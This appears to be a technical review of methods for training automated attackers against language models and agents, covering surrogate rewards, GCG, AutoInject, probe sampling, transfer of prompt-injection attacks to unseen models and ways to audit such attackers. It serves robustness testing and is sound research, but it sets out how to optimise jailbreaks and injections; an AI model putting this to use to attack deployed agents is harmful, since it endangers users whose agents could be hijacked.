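
An alternative to using a surrogate is to take a more informative score from the target itself, such as the probability that it will begin its answer by agreeing. GCG optimises this probability, which can rise gradually even while every attack fails. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, argues that it is a poor guide for prompt injection, where the agent has to call a particular tool with exactly the right details. A target can become more likely to agree without becoming more likely to make the correct call.

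In the paper that introduced it, AutoInject outperformed GCG on a set of agent tasks, succeeding 42.5% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 35.0% against Gemma3-4B, compared with 23.0% and 20.2% for GCG. Simply stating the injected instruction succeeded 11.2% and 6.7% of the time, so optimising for agreement, as GCG does, seems to help somewhat. The gap between GCG and AutoInject can't be attributed to their scores alone, because the two methods also search differently and the GCG figures come from an earlier study. A direct test would measure how well the probability of agreement predicts correct tool calls as GCG optimises it.

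AutoInject gets its denser score from a separate model, usually GPT-4o-mini, which compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to succeed. Training can therefore begin before the first success. On banking tasks, removing this score lowered AutoInject's success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against the easier target GPT-4.1-nano. The score helped much less when the attacker's weights stayed fixed and it was used only to choose among attacks, adding about 2 percentage points against GPT-5-nano.

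GPT-4o-mini makes its comparison without seeing how the target responded, so its score is another surrogate reward. An attacker could learn to write attacks that score well with GPT-4o-mini but fail on the target. To limit this, AutoInject reduces the weight on the comparison from 0.8 to 0.1 during training. But GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the lower weight matters only when something else in the group varies, such as whether an attack succeeds or whether the agent completes the user's own task. GPT-4o-mini's score could therefore keep steering the training until the end if the attacker never beats the target.

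## Checking a surrogate and interpreting its results

A developer can find out whether a rising surrogate reward means progress against the target only by testing some attempts on the target. The number of queries available for this is usually small, so the developer has to choose carefully which attempts to send and how much to conclude from the results.

### Comparing the two models' rankings

One way to use a surrogate safely is to keep measuring how far to rely on it. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this for GCG, which improves an adversarial string one token at a time. At each step, GCG makes 512 variants of the current string and keeps the one that makes the target most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Scoring all 512 on the target takes most of the running time.

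Probe sampling uses a surrogate for most of the scoring. In the main experiments the surrogate was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and one of the targets was Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-2 scores all 512 variants of the current string, and the target scores a random 32 of them. The program measures how well the two models' rankings of those 32 agree. It then sends the target the variants that GPT-2 scored best, sending fewer when the rankings agree more closely. The variant with the best score on the target becomes the next string.

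The paper defines the agreement score as

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where k is the number of variants that both models ranked and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks. Suppose GPT-2 ranks four variants 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Every rank is off by one, so Σd² is 4 and α is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

This score is easy to misread because it rescales Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, using α = (1 + ρ)/2. A score of 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated, and 0 means they are exactly reversed, though Zhao and colleagues describe 0 as "non-agreement". They send (1 − α) × 512/8 variants to the target, which is 12 when α is 0.8 and 64 when α is 0. But if the rankings were reversed, those 64 would be the variants that work worst on the target.

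The program printed in the paper uses ρ itself instead of α, so it is unclear which of the two the paper means when it gives GPT-2's average agreement with the target as 0.45. The models agree moderately if the figure is ρ, but their rankings are slightly negatively correlated if it is α. The figure is more likely ρ, since that matches the program. The target would then score about 67 variants per step instead of 512.

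On 100 harmful requests, probe sampling cut the time per step against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds and raised the success rate from 69% to 81%. Adding simulated annealing, which makes the search more random, cut the time to 1.6 seconds, with 74% success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the randomness from using a rough surrogate helps the search. The speedup is much clearer than the gain in success rate, because 12 extra successes is close to what chance could produce and any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

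Measuring agreement at every step seemed to work better than assuming a fixed value. On another 100 requests, the measured version succeeded 85% of the time, while versions with α fixed at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 succeeded 70% to 81% of the time. Success also rose with the number of variants that both models scored, from 64% with 8 to 72% with 16, 85% with 32 and 86% with 128. With only 8, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.38, so a useless surrogate can easily look like a good one.

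However, high average agreement didn't identify the best surrogate. The table shows average agreement and success rate for seven surrogates, all with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target.

| Surrogate | Average agreement | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA | 0.35 | 91 |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 85 |
| BART | 0.46 | 76 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.51 | 81 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.52 | 82 |
| TinyLlama | 0.52 | 72 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.61 | 57 |

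The correlation between the two columns is −0.86. This may be partly because higher agreement makes the program send fewer variants to the target, but that can't fully explain it. The program sent about 25 variants per step both with Flan-T5 and with GPT-2 at a fixed α of 0.6, yet success was 57% with Flan-T5 and 77% with GPT-2. Flan-T5 probably ranked typical variants well and the best ones badly. A developer who compares a surrogate with the target should therefore check the attacks that score highest on the surrogate as well as a random sample.

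Sheared-LLaMA, which did best, is a pruned version of Llama 2, so the result also fits the idea that closely related models make better surrogates. Zhao and colleagues offer this explanation.

Two features of probe sampling don't carry over to training an attacker. First, probe sampling needs the target's probabilities, which providers of closed models rarely give in full, so a developer often has only successes and failures to work with. Second, probe sampling always uses the target to make the final choice between variants, so a bad surrogate can slow the search but can't make it select a string just because the string fools the surrogate. An attacker trained only on a surrogate lacks this protection unless the developer tests it separately on the target.

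### Auditing an attacker during training

To audit an attacker, a developer freezes it, has it write new attacks on tasks kept out of training, and runs them on both the surrogate and the target. The sample should include attacks that fail on the surrogate, since only these can reveal a failure of containment, in which an attack fails on the surrogate but succeeds on the target.

Suppose an attacker beats the surrogate in 80% of attempts, and the developer has 300 target queries to spend. A random sample of 300 attempts would contain only about 60 surrogate failures. Suppose the developer instead replays 150 surrogate successes and 150 surrogate failures, and 6 of the successes and none of the failures beat the target. The estimated success rate on the target is then 0.8 × 4% = 3.2%. With 95% confidence, up to 2% of surrogate failures might still work on the target, which would add 0.2 ×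 2% = 0.4 percentage points.

That 2% comes from a simple calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A success rate of 1% is still consistent with 300 failures in a row. Yin and colleagues' GPT-5-nano attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra, which gives an upper limit of about 0.17%, but this limit applies to the average over the 180 tasks they used, with ten attempts on each. The upper limit for new tasks is higher, because ten attempts on one task provide less information than one attempt on each of ten tasks.

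The successes against Terra by the attacker that had also trained on GPT-5.6-Luna were clustered on just 11 tasks. With that much clustering, two attempts on the same task have a correlation of about 0.3, and 1,800 attempts carry as much information about new tasks as about 490 attempts on separate tasks. The limit would then rise to 0.6%. If all ten attempts on a task always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be 1.7%.

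Small audits also can't reliably detect changes in surrogate precision. If 5 of 100 surrogate successes work on the target in one audit and 1 of 100 in the next, precision may have fallen to a fifth of its earlier value, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. A developer can pool several audits or wait for a trend. Frequent audits, however, increase the risk of a false alarm. Over 20 independent audits, each with a 95% confidence limit, the chance that at least one limit is wrong is as high as 64%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% roughly doubles the upper limit on precision after 300 straight failures, from 1% to 2%.

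Even so, audits use fewer target queries than training. Twenty audits of 300 queries each use 6,000, while one of Yin and colleagues' training stages uses 27,000. The developer also needs to read the recorded successes, because against a robust target a few judge errors can outnumber the real successes.

It helps to decide in advance whether an audit should estimate a success rate or find weaknesses. A random sample of attempts gives a fair estimate of the rate. Picking the most promising attempts finds successes sooner but overstates the rate. Panfilov and colleagues tested how much this selection can help by changing the judge inside PAIR while keeping the attacker fixed. With a more capable judge, the top-ranked prompt succeeded more often, but the share of requests on which any of 25 prompts succeeded hardly changed. Careful selection therefore helps most when the developer can make only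 one or two target queries per task.

Audits have to continue because an attacker can keep improving on its training tasks after it has stopped improving on others. Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on 15 kinds of goal, such as getting a model to write insults, and tested them on different kinds, such as getting it to write malware. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but success on some of the other goals peaked earlier. They selected an attacker by its average success on the training goals. Training raised its success from 34% to 85% on those goals and from 21% to 29% on the others, but an attacker they hadn't selected scored 38% on the others. A developer who selects by success on the surrogate could likewise pass over an attacker that would do better against the real target.

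### Results on models the attacker has never met

After training, a developer can test the attacker on other models. Yin and colleagues ran their Terra attacker on six models it had never trained against. The table gives its success rates on AgentDyn in per cent.

| Model | ASR@1, all tasks | ASR@10, all tasks | ASR@10, GitHub | ASR@10, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
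| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 | 47.3 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2 | 35.5 | 46.7 | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7 | 22.3 | 43.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 20.0 |

Before training, the same attacker had an ASR@10 of zero on five of these models and 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2, so it learned attacks in training that also work on models it didn't train against. Each confirmed success also proves that the attacked model has a weakness.

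The rates are harder to compare with one another. The attacker did better on DeepSeek and Qwen than on GPT-5.6-Terra itself, where its ASR@10 was 45.0%. Those two models are probably just easier to attack. The attacker's success also depends on the tasks. Against GPT-6-Luna, its ASR@10 was 80.0% on the GitHub tasks it had practised on and 15.0% on shopping tasks. A developer who tested only on familiar tasks would greatly overestimate how well the attacker transfers.

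These results also don't show that the intermediate models were necessary for all six. Yin and colleagues didn't test the attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano against those six, and it might have beaten the easier ones.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Instead of training a language model's weights, it uses a program that learns which combinations of attack instructions work. The paper reports that after 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, one version of the program succeeded in 31.2% of attempts on Mistral-7B, compared with 36.3% for a version trained on Mistral-7B itself. A version that explored less kept 98% of the success rate it had when trained and tested on the same model. Transferred versions also did better than choosing instructions at random on the new target. These results show that the training transferred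 with some loss, but neither model is as robust as a current frontier model.

*SIR* (2026) tests transfer between stronger models, using agents that operate a computer. Its program learned general attack principles from feedback on Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers then froze and gave to the attacker for use on other models. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, success rose from 8% to 18% with one principle and to 12% with another. Comparing the same attacker with and without the principles is a good design, but the test had only 50 tasks. The larger gain is therefore from four successes to nine, which could easily be chance.

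A low transfer rate may reflect the attacker's limits more than the target's robustness. When Yin and colleagues trained their Terra attacker further on Muse-Spark-1.2, its ASR@10 on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%, and its ASR@1 from 14.2% to 61.9%. On shopping tasks, which it still hadn't practised, its ASR@10 rose from 25.0% to 74.4%. Muse-Spark-1.2 hadn't changed, so the first test had missed more than half of the cases that a better attacker could beat. The 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash is also a minimum, which further training on that model could raise.

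The same is true when nothing transfers. The injections that Shilov and colleagues transferred to GPT-5 never worked, but Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5, and its injections usually worked. Further training is easiest to justify when a few transferred attacks succeed, as in the pre-stage test.

The untrained attacker never succeeded on the GitHub tasks against Muse-Spark-1.2, so training directly against that model would probably have started with no reward. But Yin and colleagues didn't try this, so their experiment shows that a trained attacker is a good starting point but doesn't show that it is the only one.

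### Predicting success from capability

Panfilov and colleagues tried to predict attack success from benchmark scores, which could let developers avoid testing. They used 22 attacker models, which they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and 29 targets. For each of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, they ran up to four kinds of jailbreak on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and used the success rate of the most successful kind.

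They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The gap between attacker and target is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). This transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so moving from 89% to 99% counts as a bigger step than moving from 20% to 30%. For each target they then fitted the line

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

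which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to a success rate. The slope k is how steeply success falls as the target pulls ahead, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable.

The forecasts use a typical curve with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. If an attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro and a target scores 85%, δ is −1.33 and the predicted success rate is about 4%. If their scores are equal, the predicted rate is 31%.

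The position of this typical curve is uncertain. The individual curves listed in the appendix, leaving out the same four early Llama models, have a median k of 1.45 and a median b of 1.23. Those values predict 77% success at equal capability and 33% in the example. The appendix's curves are higher even though it uses fewer kinds of attack, which should lower the success rates. The choice of values affects the forecast for a particular target, but not Panfilov and colleagues' general finding that success falls once the target is more capable.

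The curves also fit some targets much better than others. On average, they explained about 60% of the variation in success between attackers on the same target (R² = 0.60). The figure was 82% for three Qwen2.5 models, but only 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for o3 and 9% for Llama-2-13B. The fits may be poor for the strongest closed models partly because every attacker was weaker than the target, which left little variation to explain. Even so, the curves are less reliable for these models, which are the kind of target that requires a surrogate.

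The main limitation of δ for choosing a surrogate is that it compares the attacker with the target and doesn't measure whether the surrogate and target share weaknesses. Two models with the same MMLU-Pro score can differ greatly in robustness. When the attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted curves predict a success rate of 95% against Qwen-2.5-32B and under 2% against Llama-2-7B. Differences in safety training, which MMLU-Pro doesn't measure, probably explain much of that gap.

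They also warn that the curves may not hold for models trained specifically to attack, because such training can make a model a much better attacker without raising its benchmark score. Yin and colleagues' Terra attacker, with only 4 billion parameters, shows how much training can improve a small model's attacks, but it used prompt injection instead of jailbreaking, so it doesn't contradict the curves. However, Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained to jailbreak one target often transfer poorly to newer ones.

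Success rates also depend on the requests. When ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, replaced HarmBench, every attacker did better, although more capable attackers still had the advantage. A success rate predicted from one benchmark may therefore be far too low or too high for another.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

An attacker that has never trained on the target is a weak test of its robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how badly weak tests can mislead. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, with attacks adapted to each one and run with plenty of computation. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

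The original tests usually used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search with a small budget. Two of the defences try to keep an agent on the user's task, one by marking which text is trusted and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. An online competition with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

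The researchers chose whichever method they expected to work best against each defence and used each defence's own test, so the success rates don't show which defence is strongest. However, they show that the earlier low rates were due to the attacks used. The researchers also checked the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting the scoring.

A transferred attacker falls between a fixed list of attacks and an adaptive attack, because it writes new attacks for each task but learned from a model other than the target. Against Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, which its developers trained to resist adaptive injections, AgentDyn's standard attack succeeded 3.6% of the time, while Yin and colleagues' transferred attacker succeeded 49.0% on a single attempt. An attacker trained on Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD itself would probably do better still. The 3.6% alone would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.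 If the transferred attacker had also scored 3.6%, that wouldn't have been much better evidence of robustness.

A developer who wants to claim that a target is robust has to let the attacker learn from the target, with enough computation to have a fair chance. *The Attacker Moves Second* suggests that a defence shouldn't count as robust if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome it in a day. Surrogate training can strengthen the test by giving the attacker a better start, but the final stage has to use the target. If the attack still fails, the developer has learned only that this attacker didn't succeed with this amount of computation.

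### Showing that the surrogate helped

A successful attack on the target doesn't prove that training on the surrogate was worthwhile. The attacker may have succeeded without that training, or another part of the method may explain the success. The table lists comparisons that distinguish these explanations. In each comparison, every attacker should face the real target on the same unseen tasks, with the same judge and number of attempts.

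| Compare the surrogate-trained attacker with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| The same attacker before training | Training helped at all |
| An attacker trained directly on the target at equal total cost | The surrogate was a better use of the budget |
| An attacker trained for as long on a different surrogate | This surrogate helped, or any practice would have |
| The full method without the surrogate | Other parts of the method explain the gain |
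| Repeated runs of each attacker | The difference is larger than chance |

Direct training with the same total number of queries is the most important of these and the easiest to get wrong. Yin and colleagues' three-stage curriculum would use 81,000 queries at the default settings, while training directly on GPT-5.6-Terra for one stage would use 27,000. If the untrained attacker had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt, the shorter run would have a 24% chance of finding at least one success, and a run of 81,000 queries would have a 56% chance. Direct training scored 0%. A run of 81,000 queries might well have scored 0% too, but Yin and colleagues don't report one.

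Two runs can cost the same even if they use different numbers of queries. If a surrogate query costs a tenth as much as a target query, 27,000 surrogate queries followed by 27,000 target queries cost the same as 29,700 target queries. The direct run would then need to be only 10% longer for a fair comparison, which adds little expense. The budget for the surrogate method should also include the audits and any surrogates or sequences of models that the developer tried and abandoned. When the constraint is the number of queries a provider will allow before banning the account, the fair comparison is between runs with equal numbers of target queries, with the surrogate's cost reported separately.

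Existing studies cover different parts of the table. Auto-RT tests its method with only the surrogate removed. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker directly on the original model, but they didn't compare its performance on that model with that of the attacker trained on degraded copies. *GPT-Red* compares OpenAI's trained attacker with an untrained GPT-5.5 in the same attack software on ten unseen data-theft scenarios. This separates the effect of training from that of the software, but it can't show what any particular practice opponent contributed.

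Comparing one surrogate-trained run with one directly trained run can easily give the wrong answer. Shilov and colleagues' two identical runs ended 34 percentage points apart, so a surrogate-trained attacker could beat a directly trained one by 20 points in one run each even if the surrogate made no difference. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, but three or four shorter runs of each kind, all tested on the target, would be better evidence than one long run of each.
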